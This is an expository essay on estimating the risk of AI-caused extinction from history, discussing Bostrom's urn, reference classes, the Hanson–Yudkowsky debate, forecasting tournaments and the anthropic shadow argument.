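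A person may reasonably be unsure whether AI is the same kind of case as earlier technologies, and this doubt can matter more than the record. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates a very low risk, the result holds only if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability of disaster is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

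Suppose someone estimates from history that the chance of extinction from AI is 1 in 10,000, but admits a 10 percent chance that the comparison with earlier technologies is wrong. Suppose also that the risk is 5 percent if the comparison is wrong. The total risk is then 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.51 percent, which is about fifty times the original estimate and comes almost entirely from the case in which the comparison is wrong.

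Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider as their test case because its published risk estimates were so low that even a small chance of error could exceed them. Their formula does not make every risk large, though. The 5 percent in the example is invented, and defending such a number requires an argument based on facts about AI.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have drawn many balls, mostly white and none black, and they can't put one back because nobody can un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks no black ball has come out because "we have just been lucky," not because policy has been careful.

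Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that physicists in the 1930s had found an easy way to make a nuclear bomb using only glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept such a simple method secret or confiscated all the glass. Among millions of people able to destroy a city, a few would have wanted to. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and it is only by luck that these are very hard to produce.

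Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless governments gain much greater powers of policing and global cooperation. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. That is far short of extinction, though he also describes a stronger version of the hypothesis about extinction and other permanent disasters. He says it is an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

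We can't settle the question from the record either. Suppose an urn of 1,000 balls contains either no black balls or exactly one. If it contains one, the probability of missing it in 24 draws is 976/1000, or 97.6 percent. A clean record is almost equally likely either way, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the safe urn is only 1.02. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply to Bostrom on the Progress Forum, calls his hypothesis "undecidable via statistical analysis" until someone draws a black ball or the urn is empty. This weakens Bostrom's remark about luck as much as it weakens the reassuring view, because people were lucky only if they had a real chance of drawing a black ball, and we can't tell from the draws alone whether they did.

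Even people who accept the urn have to decide what counts as a draw. *A toy model for technological existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies Laplace's rule to it, using black balls to mean technologies that cause human extinction. After n clean draws, the chance of at least one black ball in the next m is m / (n + m + 1). The writer tried four ways of counting:

| What counts as a draw | Chance of extinction in the next century |
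|---|---|
| Each year since farming began, about 10,000 years ago | 1% |
| Each year of the last 250 | 28% |
| Each year of each person's life since 1750 | 62% |
| Each billion dollars of economic output since 1750 | 90% |

The estimates rise because more and more of the draws lie in the future. If the world economy keeps growing at 2 percent a year, it will produce almost ten times as much in the next century as it has since 1750. The writer doubts that anyone should take the model literally. A commenter beneath the post thinks Laplace's rule tends to give probabilities that are too high, since the urn may contain no black balls at all. The table of priors above suggests this objection is strong. But the model shows that a record without extinction is less reassuring if inventors are about to draw much faster than before.

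In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects, more basically, that the urn makes invention look random. Engineers develop a technology in steps that depend on earlier ones, so he thinks researchers could map which technologies lead to which others and mark the dangerous branches in advance. He writes that "we should look into the urn" and leave the black balls there. He compares the task to repairing a car, which looks hopeless to the owner but not to a mechanic who knows how the parts fit together. He presents this as an addition to Bostrom's policy proposals, not a refutation. Bostrom admits that a more realistic urn would have balls of different textures, and that texture would have some relation to colour.

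Ćirković is probably too hopeful about mapping technologies that nobody has thought of yet, and he concedes that critics will say so. His criticism is much stronger for a technology that people are already building. AI researchers can test their systems and study how they behave, which is like feeling the ball before taking it out. If texture helps predict a ball's colour, they should rely on it more than on the colours of the last 24 balls.

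### The reference class problem

Some past cases are more relevant than others, so we have to choose which ones to count. The logician John Venn described the difficulty in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). An Englishman with consumption belongs to both groups, so the two statistics support opposite answers about whether he should go. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

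The best solution would be to look up how consumptive Englishmen get on in Madeira. Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem its name in the twentieth century, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works well for life insurance, because a company can look up thousands of people of the same age, sex and medical history. It works badly for AI because the class of general-purpose technologies is very broad but has only 24 members, and each restriction that brings the cases closer to AI removes most of them. If we count only technologies that can pursue goals on their own, we are left with AI.

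Some reference classes are less reassuring. Bostrom notes that while no civilization seems to have destroyed itself with its own inventions, several have fallen to inventions made elsewhere. European ships and weapons were catastrophic for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and the technology of *Homo sapiens* probably contributed to the extinction of the Neanderthals. People who think of advanced AI as a tool will group it with the steam engine, but those who think of it as a more capable newcomer may group it with the Europeans who reached Tasmania.

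### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the outside view

People can predict an outcome by thinking through the details of the case, which psychologists call the inside view, or by looking at how similar cases turned out, which they call the outside view. The outside view is often more accurate. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average the students predicted 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it could, but they took 55. A student who had asked how long last year's theses took would have made a better prediction.

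In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how far this lesson extends to AI, mostly on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson took an outside view based on the history of economic growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, about every 1,000 years after they began to farm, and about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Farming multiplied the speed of growth by about 250 and industry by about 67. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. Hanson thought machine intelligence might cause such a jump. But because innovations had usually spread to many people and firms, he doubted that a single AI system could race ahead of everyone else and take over the world.

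Yudkowsky thought that one system could. An AI able to improve its own design would get better at making further improvements, and he saw nothing in farming or industry that worked this way. He often pointed out that the human brain is only about three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet humans have been to the Moon. In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), he accepted that the outside view works best when a new case resembles the old ones as closely as one student's thesis resembles another's. When a new cause is at work, he preferred to reason about that cause, while claiming less precision. Two years later, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he complained that people use the phrase to end an argument, with each side picking a reference class that suits it and refusing to discuss anything else.

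Yudkowsky was right that an outside view is only as good as its reference class. Hanson's forecast depended on only two earlier jumps in growth, a much shorter record than the 24 technologies. That record led him to expect radical change, which would surprise people who cite the outside view to dismiss radical predictions about AI.

But Yudkowsky's method has a serious weakness, because someone can answer any historical comparison by insisting that AI is different. If people say that humans have always kept control of their machines, the reply is that no machine was ever so intelligent. If they say that shortages of chips and electricity will slow AI down, the reply is that an intelligent enough AI will find a way round them. No evidence could refute someone who argues this way. It would be fairer to name the difference that matters, explain how it would lead to disaster, and say what we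 should expect to see if the explanation is wrong. Likewise, people who think AI is similar to electricity should say which similarity would keep us safe.

*Making AI Inevitable* argues that such disputes rest largely on beliefs about technological change. If so, more facts about printing or electricity would not settle them.

### How forecasters have used the record

The largest test of how people weigh such evidence was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and 89 superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests about politics and economics. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. The organizers offered prizes for good forecasts and good explanations.

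| Median forecast, by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of people die within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The figures for extinction caused by AI come from AI experts and superforecasters, whose estimates hardly moved closer after months of discussion. The superforecasters' estimate was 0.38 percent. To reach that by Laplace's rule, they would have needed a record of about 260 cases as dangerous as AI without an extinction, and no such record exists. So they can't have got their estimate just by counting past technologies. They must also have had beliefs about how hard it is to kill everyone and how powerful AI would become. The experts were not a neutral sample, since about 40 percent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members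 worry about AI.

Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, the institute asked some people for percentages and others for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", after showing the second group examples of rare events. The second group's median estimate of extinction risk was thousands of times lower. Readers who commented on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the post that presented the tournament's results, disagreed about the reason. One suspected that the examples had lowered the answers. Another thought that asking for odds would be enough to lower them, because people usually see odds in contexts like lotteries. The difference between 3 percent and 0.38 percent is much smaller than the effect of changing the question.

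For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute spent eight weeks of 2023 studying why people disagreed. It recruited 11 people worried about AI, mostly specialists, and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. The two groups read each other's arguments, met in video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. At the start, the worried group put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a permanent collapse by 2100 at 25 percent, and the sceptics at 0.1 percent. By the end, the figures were 20 percent and 0.12 percent.

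The participants understood each other's reasons quite well, and no question they expected to be resolved by 2030 would have closed more than a small part of the gap between them. The researchers concluded that much of the disagreement came from broader views about how the world works. The sceptics gave more weight to how slowly technology had changed societies in the past, while the worried group was more willing to reason from what a system more capable than people could do. This resembles the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

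The two groups disagreed less about the distant future. The sceptics' median probability that AI would lead to extinction or some other extremely bad outcome within the next thousand years was 30 percent, and the worried group's was 40 percent. This question covered more than extinction, so we can't compare these numbers directly with those for 2100. But many of the sceptics evidently expected the danger to arrive later, and did not regard the history of technology as a reason to think that AI would always be safe.

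### Accuracy about progress and accuracy about extinction

By 2025 the institute could check the tournament's short-term forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Across four questions about AI, three on standard tests and one on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts had given an average probability of 25 percent to what happened, and the superforecasters 10 percent. The largest surprise was the result on the Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6 percent and the superforecasters 2.3 percent.

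This counts against anyone who assumed that AI would improve as gradually as most earlier technologies. But it doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction. The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all the short-term questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology. The institute also found no clear relationship between how accurate participants were and how likely they thought extinction was.

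A forecast of extinction from AI combines at least two judgments: whether AI will become powerful enough to kill everyone, and whether it will do so if it can. The Olympiad result is evidence only about the first. Suppose one superforecaster reached 0.38 percent by multiplying a 20 percent chance that AI will become powerful enough by 2100 by a 1.9 percent chance that it will then kill everyone. If she becomes certain that AI will be powerful enough, her estimate rises fivefold to 1.9 percent, still below the experts' 3 percent. Suppose another reached 0.38 percent by multiplying 95 percent by 0.4 percent. He already expected powerful AI, so faster progress barely changes his estimate.

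Rapid progress could also affect the chance of disaster once AI is powerful, since people would have less time to find and correct its faults. The size of that effect depends on how AI systems behave and how well people can control them. A forecaster who predicted the mathematics result correctly may know no more about this than one who missed it. Waiting won't tell us who was right either, because if people are still here in 2100, forecasts of 3 percent and 0.38 percent will both look reasonable.

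## Why might survivors underestimate the danger?

If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to see that the forecasts were too optimistic. According to the selection argument, people looking back at past inventions would likewise find no human extinction in the record, however dangerous those inventions had been.

Suppose a technology has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in each of 1,000 worlds, and a 90 percent chance in each of another 1,000. About 990 worlds in the first group survive and about 100 in the second. In the other 910, nobody is left to record the extinction. Historians in all 1,090 surviving worlds write, correctly, that no technology has ever caused extinction, whether their world faced the 1 percent risk or the 90 percent risk.

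### Ćirković's model

The argument took its modern form in a dispute about life on other planets. Supporters of the "rare Earth" hypothesis think intelligent life is very uncommon, partly because it needs the right amount of catastrophe. The asteroid that struck the Earth around the time the dinosaurs died out, about 65 million years ago, was 10 to 20 kilometres across. A smaller one might have spared the dinosaurs, and a much larger one might have killed the ancestors of humans too. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, replied that we can't use Earth's past to infer how often catastrophes strike planets in general, because humans could only have evolved where the catastrophes were survivable.

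He illustrated this with a simple model. P is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given period, and Q is the chance that observers, or the ancestors they will descend from, survive it. There are three possible histories:

- No catastrophe happens, with probability 1 − P, and observers exist afterwards.
- A catastrophe happens and they survive it, with probability PQ.
- A catastrophe happens and they don't survive it, with probability P(1 − Q).

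Observers exist only in the first two histories, whose probabilities add up to 1 − P + PQ. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that observers find a catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković considered an eruption like that of Toba, a volcano in Sumatra that exploded about 74,000 years ago. He supposed that such an eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a million years and that humans have a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets, 500 would have no eruption, and only 50 of the other 500 would still have observers. Of the 550 planets with observers, 50, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their past. Observers who took that frequency for the true chance would estimate it at about 9 percent, which is 5.5 times too low.

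The number 5.5 is a value of Ćirković's overconfidence parameter, which is P divided by the frequency that survivors find. This ratio simplifies to (1 − P + PQ) / Q. A value of 1 means no bias.

| Chance of surviving the catastrophe (Q) | Overconfidence if P is 50% | Overconfidence if P is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 50.5 | 99 |
| 0% | No limit | No limit |

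The bias is worst for catastrophes that are both deadly and rare. But it misleads only survivors who read the risk straight off the record. If survivors find catastrophes with frequency f, and know Q from studying volcanoes, they can run the formula backwards:

P = f / (Q + f(1 − Q))

With f at 1/11 and Q at 0.1, the formula gives the correct answer of 50 percent. If nobody can survive, both f and Q are zero, and the formula gives 0/0, which leaves the probability undetermined. So survivors can use this method to correct for a catastrophe that usually kills everyone, but not for one that always does.

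The frequency f is also an average over many planets. People on a single planet find one eruption or none, and can't learn f from that.

### Catastrophes in the shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom developed the model further in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) and named the effect. They imagined a chart of Earth's catastrophes, plotted by date and severity. Small catastrophes can appear at any date. Very severe ones can appear only in the distant past, because life seems to need tens of millions of years to recover from a mass extinction. The empty corner, where catastrophes would be both severe and recent, is the anthropic shadow. Geologists will never find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck within the last million years, but this doesn't show that no such asteroid is coming.

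The bias affects estimates of a hazard when it could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, scientists are still uncertain about it, and they estimate its frequency mainly from traces on Earth. Better evidence can remove the bias. For example, astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids over the next century by looking for the asteroids themselves rather than relying on craters. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reports that astronomers have found four asteroids over 10 kilometres across in orbits near the Earth's and think there are no others. He says none of the four will hit us in the next hundred years.

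Ćirković and his co-authors also worked out what survivors could learn from several periods in a row. In this version, each period has some chance of a disaster, and each disaster has some chance of killing everyone. If people start by treating every value of both chances as equally likely, and then live through four periods without a disaster, their average estimate of the chance of a disaster in the next period is 1 in 6. But their average estimate of the chance that a disaster would kill everyone stays at one half, where it began. If they had lived through two disasters instead, that estimate would have fallen to one quarter. So people who have never seen a disaster can learn that disasters are uncommon, but not how likely they are to survive one.

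Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone. They applied this to a well-known argument about particle colliders. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which empty space collapses into a more stable state. The collapse would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Hut and Rees offered the reassurance that cosmic rays had long caused even more energetic collisions on the Earth and the Moon, and physicists later said the same about strangelets. But nobody could have lived to observe a vacuum decay nearby. The Moon is no use as a separate test, because a collapse there would have reached the Earth just over a second later.

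### The date of Earth's formation

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had already looked for evidence that our own survival would not bias, starting with planets whose destruction would not have killed us. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has become a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years, so such disasters must be rare, unless the destruction of one planet would also have destroyed ours. This test does not work for vacuum decay, because the light from it would reach us no earlier than the collapse itself.

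To avoid this problem, they used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would last that long, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier.

Suppose that equal numbers of habitable planets formed 5 billion and 9 billion years after the Big Bang, and that observers take equally long to evolve on both. If a region of space lasts 10 billion years on average, about 40 percent of the planets with observers will be from the later group. If it lasts only 1 billion years on average, fewer than 2 percent will be. So even though all these observers have survived, those on the later planets have some evidence that catastrophes are rare.

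Tegmark and Bostrom did this calculation using an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date. They concluded with 95 percent confidence that sterilizing catastrophes are more than 2.5 billion years apart on average. The figure was 1.6 billion years at 99 percent confidence and 1.1 billion at 99.9 percent, which puts the yearly risk at roughly one in a billion or less. Physicists who reviewed the Brookhaven collider had suggested that nature would set off such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would. On that assumption, the yearly risk from colliders is less than one in a trillion.

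The estimate of planet formation could be off by about 20 percent, which hardly matters. The assumption that we can treat the Earth as a random draw from all the planets with observers is more important, and philosophers disagree about when this kind of reasoning is sound. The bound also doesn't cover dangers that exist only because someone invented something. Tegmark and Bostrom list nuclear war, engineered microbes and nanotechnology among the disasters it leaves out.

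### The age of the human species

Another way to limit the risk from nature is to ask how long people have already survived it. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this approach because it covers every natural hazard at once, including those that nobody has thought of. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the probability of lasting t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. Older fossils, or the record of the whole genus *Homo*, give stricter bounds:

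| Survival record | Yearly risk that leaves a 1 in 10 chance of lasting so long | Yearly risk that leaves a 1 in 1,000,000 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern humans, from fossils in Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (modern humans, from a fossil in Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

One objection is that only a species that had survived a long time could develop the science to date its own fossils. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with four models of how long it takes a species to become capable of such research. In the simplest model, a species has the same chance of gaining this ability each year. Even if that would normally take billions of years, the 1 in 87,000 bound rises only to about 1 in 53,000. The increase is small because, if extinction were very likely each year,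 nearly all the species that gained the ability before dying out would have done so unusually early. They would find that they had existed for perhaps a thousand years, rather than 200,000.

The opposite extreme is a model in which science always takes exactly the same time to appear, say 200,000 years. Every species that develops science has then survived at least that long, however high the risk was, so its survival is no evidence about the risk. In the remaining models, the chance of developing science rises over time, or science requires several steps in a row. The bias is severe in these models only if science is practically impossible early on. With 16 steps, for example, the bias can be large enough to undo the 1 in 14,000 bound, but the chance of science appearing within the first 10,000 years is then less than one in a trillion.

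Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think nobody should be that certain about the timing. They point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If some groups were more than 100,000 years ahead of others, the timing can't have been fixed. This is good evidence about tools and art but weaker evidence about science, which depends on farming and cities. People in several parts of the world began farming within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, so climate may have limited how early farming could start more than the evidence from tools suggests.

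Other species provide the better support for these bounds. Fossils suggest that a typical mammal species faces a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 560,000 at most, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. People could have evolved whether or not most other mammals survived, so selection can hardly have distorted those figures much.

Toba also looks less like a lucky escape than it did in 2007. Some researchers had argued that the eruption reduced the human population to around 1,000. Later studies found no sign of a long volcanic winter in mud taken from Lake Malawi, and evidence that people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. Most great apes also show no population collapse at that time. If Toba had nearly killed everyone, it should have done more harm to other species, so the 10 percent chance of survival in Ćirković's example is probably much too low.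 The formula is still right, but the example probably overstates the bias.

### From asteroids to inventions

Neither of these methods gives a useful bound on the risk from technology. The long survival of *Homo sapiens* is informative about natural hazards because they were present all that time, but nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945. By the same formula, even with a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 35, humanity would have a 1 in 10 chance of surviving those 81 years. At that rate, the chance of extinction within a century would be 94 percent. Hardly anyone thinks nuclear weapons are that dangerous, but 81 years of survival can't justify that confidence on its own, even before allowing for any selection effect. AI systems powerful enough to threaten extinction may not exist yet, in which case there is no record of surviving them.

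Inventions are also few and varied. The same value of P can describe asteroid impacts from one million years to the next, but a nuclear bomb and an engineered virus each need their own. P is practically zero for most of the technologies that people cite when they say AI will turn out well, such as the telephone, so the selection argument makes no difference in those cases.

We also have no equivalent of the other planets or the other mammals for comparison, because nobody has watched another species invent nuclear weapons or AI. Ćirković and colleagues say that it is generally difficult to learn about human-made hazards from the statistics of the distant past, but they describe a remedy that doesn't need statistics. Astronomers know that a black hole is very unlikely to hit the Earth because they know roughly what the Sun's neighbourhood contains, not because none has hit it so far. The equivalent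 for AI would be to study the systems themselves.

Ord's estimates show how far apart natural and human-made risks may be. In *The Precipice* (2020), he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10,000 from supervolcanoes and 1 in a million from asteroids and comets. For engineered pandemics he gives 1 in 30, and for AI that doesn't share human aims, 1 in 10. He counts a permanent collapse of civilization as an existential catastrophe, as well as extinction. He told 80,000 Hours that these figures are subjective and that the book doesn't compel readers to accept them. The long record of natural hazards limits how high his figures for volcanoes and asteroids could reasonably be, but nothing comparable limits his figure for AI.

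Human inventions might also set off a natural disaster that survivors have underestimated. *A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin, 2022) calls this "anthropic fragility". Suppose that planets like the Earth have a 50 percent chance of a sterilizing disaster every 100 million years. The Earth's chance of lasting 4.5 billion years would then have been about one in 35 trillion. Even so, it would probably have tens of millions of years left, which is plenty of time for people to protect themselves. But the disaster could be overdue, like the bursting of an overfilled balloon, and a small disturbance might trigger it. The paper's main concern is runaway global warming, and it also mentions colliders and nuclear war.

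This is a real gap in any argument that the Earth has withstood everything so far. But it is hard to act on, because the same reasoning would apply to almost any new activity, and Turchin accepts that nobody can tell from the past alone which activities are risky. Climate scientists can at least study the physics of warming directly. This reasoning also has little to do with AI, since AI has no natural version that could be overdue.

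### Applying the argument to the Cold War

Most people who apply the selection argument to technology are thinking of the Cold War. The LessWrong post *We live in the luckiest timeline* lists dozens of nuclear close calls and laboratory accidents, and concludes that surviving them gives "basically zero insight" into the probability of existential risks. The writer warns against using nuclear treaties and laboratory safety rules as proof that governments can manage AI, because we would still be here to cite them even if they had worked only by luck.

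A commenter beneath the post objects that none of the listed events could have killed everyone, and that a nuclear war would have killed at most a quarter of the world's people. The writer answers that a smaller catastrophe still leaves fewer people to look back on it. That is correct, but the effect is small. If a nuclear war had a 50 percent chance of happening and Q, the share of people who survive it, were 0.75, about 43 percent of survivors would have a war in their past, and the overconfidence parameter would be only 1.17. If the commenter is right about the death toll, selection explains very little of why there was no nuclear war.

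In another LessWrong discussion, *Nuclear war anthropics*, someone asks why Ord and the podcast host Julia Galef did not mention selection when they discussed the Cold War in 2021. Galef's estimates of the risk at each dangerous moment had seemed reasonable individually but too high when combined, as we might expect if people survived to make such estimates only in lucky worlds. The post also quotes Ord's view in *The Precipice* that selection effects don't seem to have distorted the historical record much, though he adds that only a handful of papers exist on the subject and that some problems of method remain.

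One reply suggests that if nuclear war had been very likely, many histories should include one that left survivors, so we should be surprised to find ourselves in a history without one. Another compares a family in Washington with one in New Zealand. The absence of nuclear war is more informative to the New Zealanders because they would probably have lived to see one, while the family in Washington would probably have died in it.

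### Two forms of the claim

People use "anthropic shadow" to mean either of two claims. The weaker claim is that, averaged across all the histories that could have happened, survivors find fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate would produce. EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* defines the term in roughly this way. The weaker claim follows from Ćirković's formula whenever a catastrophe is possible and would reduce the chance that observers exist. It doesn't specify how large the bias is, and survivors can sometimes correct for it.

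The strong form of the claim is that survival is no evidence about risk, so someone who learns that nothing has killed everyone should be exactly as worried as before. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* disputes the Cold War version of this claim, which holds that people who find themselves living after the Cold War should not change their estimate of how dangerous it was. Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* also rejects the bias that Ćirković and his co-authors described.

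The two forms can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose that people have lived through three technologies, and that either each had a 50 percent chance of causing extinction or each had a 1 percent chance. We start by thinking the two figures equally likely. The chance of surviving all three is 12.5 percent on the first figure and 97 percent on the second. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, the probability that the technologies were very dangerous falls from 50 percent to about 11 percent. If the strong form is right, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50 percent, so the clean record gives no reason for reassurance or for extra alarm.

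The weak form doesn't imply the strong one. The strong form follows only if we take it for granted that there are people to look at the record, and ask only what they would find. In the example of the 2,000 worlds, this means comparing what the historians in the two groups wrote, and they wrote the same thing. Critics of the strong form think we should also count the worlds that still have historians, which number 990 in the safe group and 100 in the dangerous group.

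## Is survival still evidence of safety?

Teruji Thomas, a philosopher who wrote his 2024 paper at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, is one of these critics. He makes three claims about disasters that could end life on Earth:

1. Life has survived for a very long time, which is evidence that such disasters are rare.
2. If we take that survival for granted, the disasters we find in the past point to a true rate higher than the observed one.
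3. These effects cancel out, so with a long enough record the observed rate is close to the true one.

Thomas agrees with Ćirković and his co-authors that survivors tend to find too few disasters in their past, but thinks they forgot that survival is itself evidence. He argues that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and that it doesn't matter in itself that we could hardly have had any other.

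### The supervolcano and the barking dog

Thomas tests this on a simplified version of the Toba example. One person lives in each generation, P is the chance of an eruption before each generation, and Q is again the chance of surviving one. Jack, who belongs to a late generation, knows Q and wants to estimate P from the geological record. He finds some eruptions, none of which killed everyone. Thomas thinks Jack should treat this record as he would a series of coin flips, and conclude that P is close to the frequency of eruptions in it.

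To show why, he imagines a man called Jacob who flips a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. Each time it does, his dog Gemma may bark. Today she stays quiet. If Jacob hadn't watched the coin, her silence would suggest that heads were rare. But he has counted the heads, and given that count, the chance that Gemma barked doesn't depend on how the coin is weighted, so her silence is no further evidence about the weighting. Jack's case has the same structure, with eruptions in place of heads and a fatal eruption in place of a bark.

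A numerical example shows how the effects cancel. Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1 in 11 or 1 in 2, and people have a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption. Jack's people have lived through 11 periods and had one eruption.

| What Jack learns | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survived all 11 periods | 39.1% | 0.14% | 281 to 1 for the lower chance |
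| There was one eruption, given that they survived | 9.9% | 38.6% | 3.9 to 1 for the higher chance |
| Both together | 3.9% | 0.05% | 72 to 1 for the lower chance |

Among survivors, the number of eruptions alone favours the higher chance, as we would expect from the selection argument. But survival favours the lower chance far more strongly. Together they favour the lower chance by 72 to 1, the same ratio Jacob would get from one head in 11 flips.

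This is why Jack should not multiply his estimate by 5.5, the overconfidence factor that Ćirković and his co-authors calculated for this case. The factor is for predicting the frequency of eruptions from P. If Jack already knew that P was 50 percent, he should expect to find eruptions in only about 1 period in 11, because histories with more of them have usually ended. But Jack knows the frequency and wants to find P. If he multiplied 1 in 11 by 5.5, he would get a P of 50 percent, and his evidence is 72 times less probable if P is 50 percent than if P is 1 in 11. Thomas compares the mistake to that of a doctor who treats a negative test as proof of health, even though the patient was almost certain to have the disease before the test.

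The factor does apply to someone who surveys many surviving planets after a single period, because most of the planets with eruptions are missing from the survey. Jack has followed one planet from the beginning, so no periods are missing from his record.

If every eruption is fatal, Q is zero, and Jack knows without digging that there have been no eruptions. Ćirković and his co-authors would say that he should put no confidence in that record. Thomas replies that a long record should still make Jack confident that P is close to zero. An estimate of zero will be too low if P is even slightly higher, but the same is true for someone who estimates a coin's chance of heads as zero after seeing it land tails 1,000 times in a row, and that person's existence never depended on the coin.

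### Jack and Jill

Jack may seem to differ from Jacob because a fatal eruption would have prevented Jack from existing. Thomas responds with the example of Jill, who studies Earth's history from Mars, where nothing threatens to kill everyone. She would have been alive to observe a fatal eruption on Earth. If the anthropic shadow matters, Jack and Jill should reach different estimates of P.

But we can suppose that both know how often Earth's volcanoes erupted, that Jack and Jill both exist, and which generation each belongs to. Their knowledge then differs only in that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill. This could affect their estimates only if being Jack were more likely on some values of P than on others. Given that both exist, each identity has a probability of one half whatever P is. So if Jill should believe that P is close to the observed frequency, Jack should too.

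The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that Jill should reason like someone flipping a coin. Unlike Jacob's coin, Earth's volcanoes affect how many people ever live. Suppose Jill starts out not knowing which person she is. If Earth died early, there are fewer people she could be, so learning that she is Jill would favour histories in which Earth died early. Depending on her starting beliefs, this could raise her estimate of the danger.

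Thomas replies that people in ordinary situations should match their beliefs to the chances they know, without first working out what they would have believed if they hadn't known who, where or when they were. He expects some philosophers to disagree, but the alternative is awkward for everyday reasoning, because it would require us to know how a coin flip will affect the world's population before we could call it fifty-fifty.

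### Two ways to study centenarians

Ord has described the anthropic shadow as a form of survivorship bias. Thomas points out that whether survivors mislead us depends on how we came to observe them. For example, if a researcher goes looking for centenarians and finds ten who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none has had a fatal heart attack is almost no evidence about the diet. The researcher would have found some centenarians even if the diet were unhealthy.

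Now suppose David picked ten people at random when they were young, and all ten reached 100. If the diet doubles a person's chance of living that long, and their fates are independent, this result is 2¹⁰ (1,024) times as likely as it would be if the diet made no difference. Their survival is therefore evidence that the diet works, which it wasn't in the earlier version, even though David ends up with ten healthy old people in both.

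Thomas uses the example of a fishing net to show that we can have evidence against something even if we couldn't have observed it. Sarah's net has six-inch holes, so it can't catch small fish, and she catches only big ones. Ordinarily, her catch is no evidence of whether the pond contains small fish. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that there are no small ones.

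Whether our survival is evidence of safety depends on whether we resemble the centenarians David sought out or the ones he followed from youth. We didn't choose this planet from a list of planets whose people had survived. But we couldn't have found ourselves on a planet that had already lost all its people, and if there are many planets, this may be a kind of selection.

### The two earlier bounds

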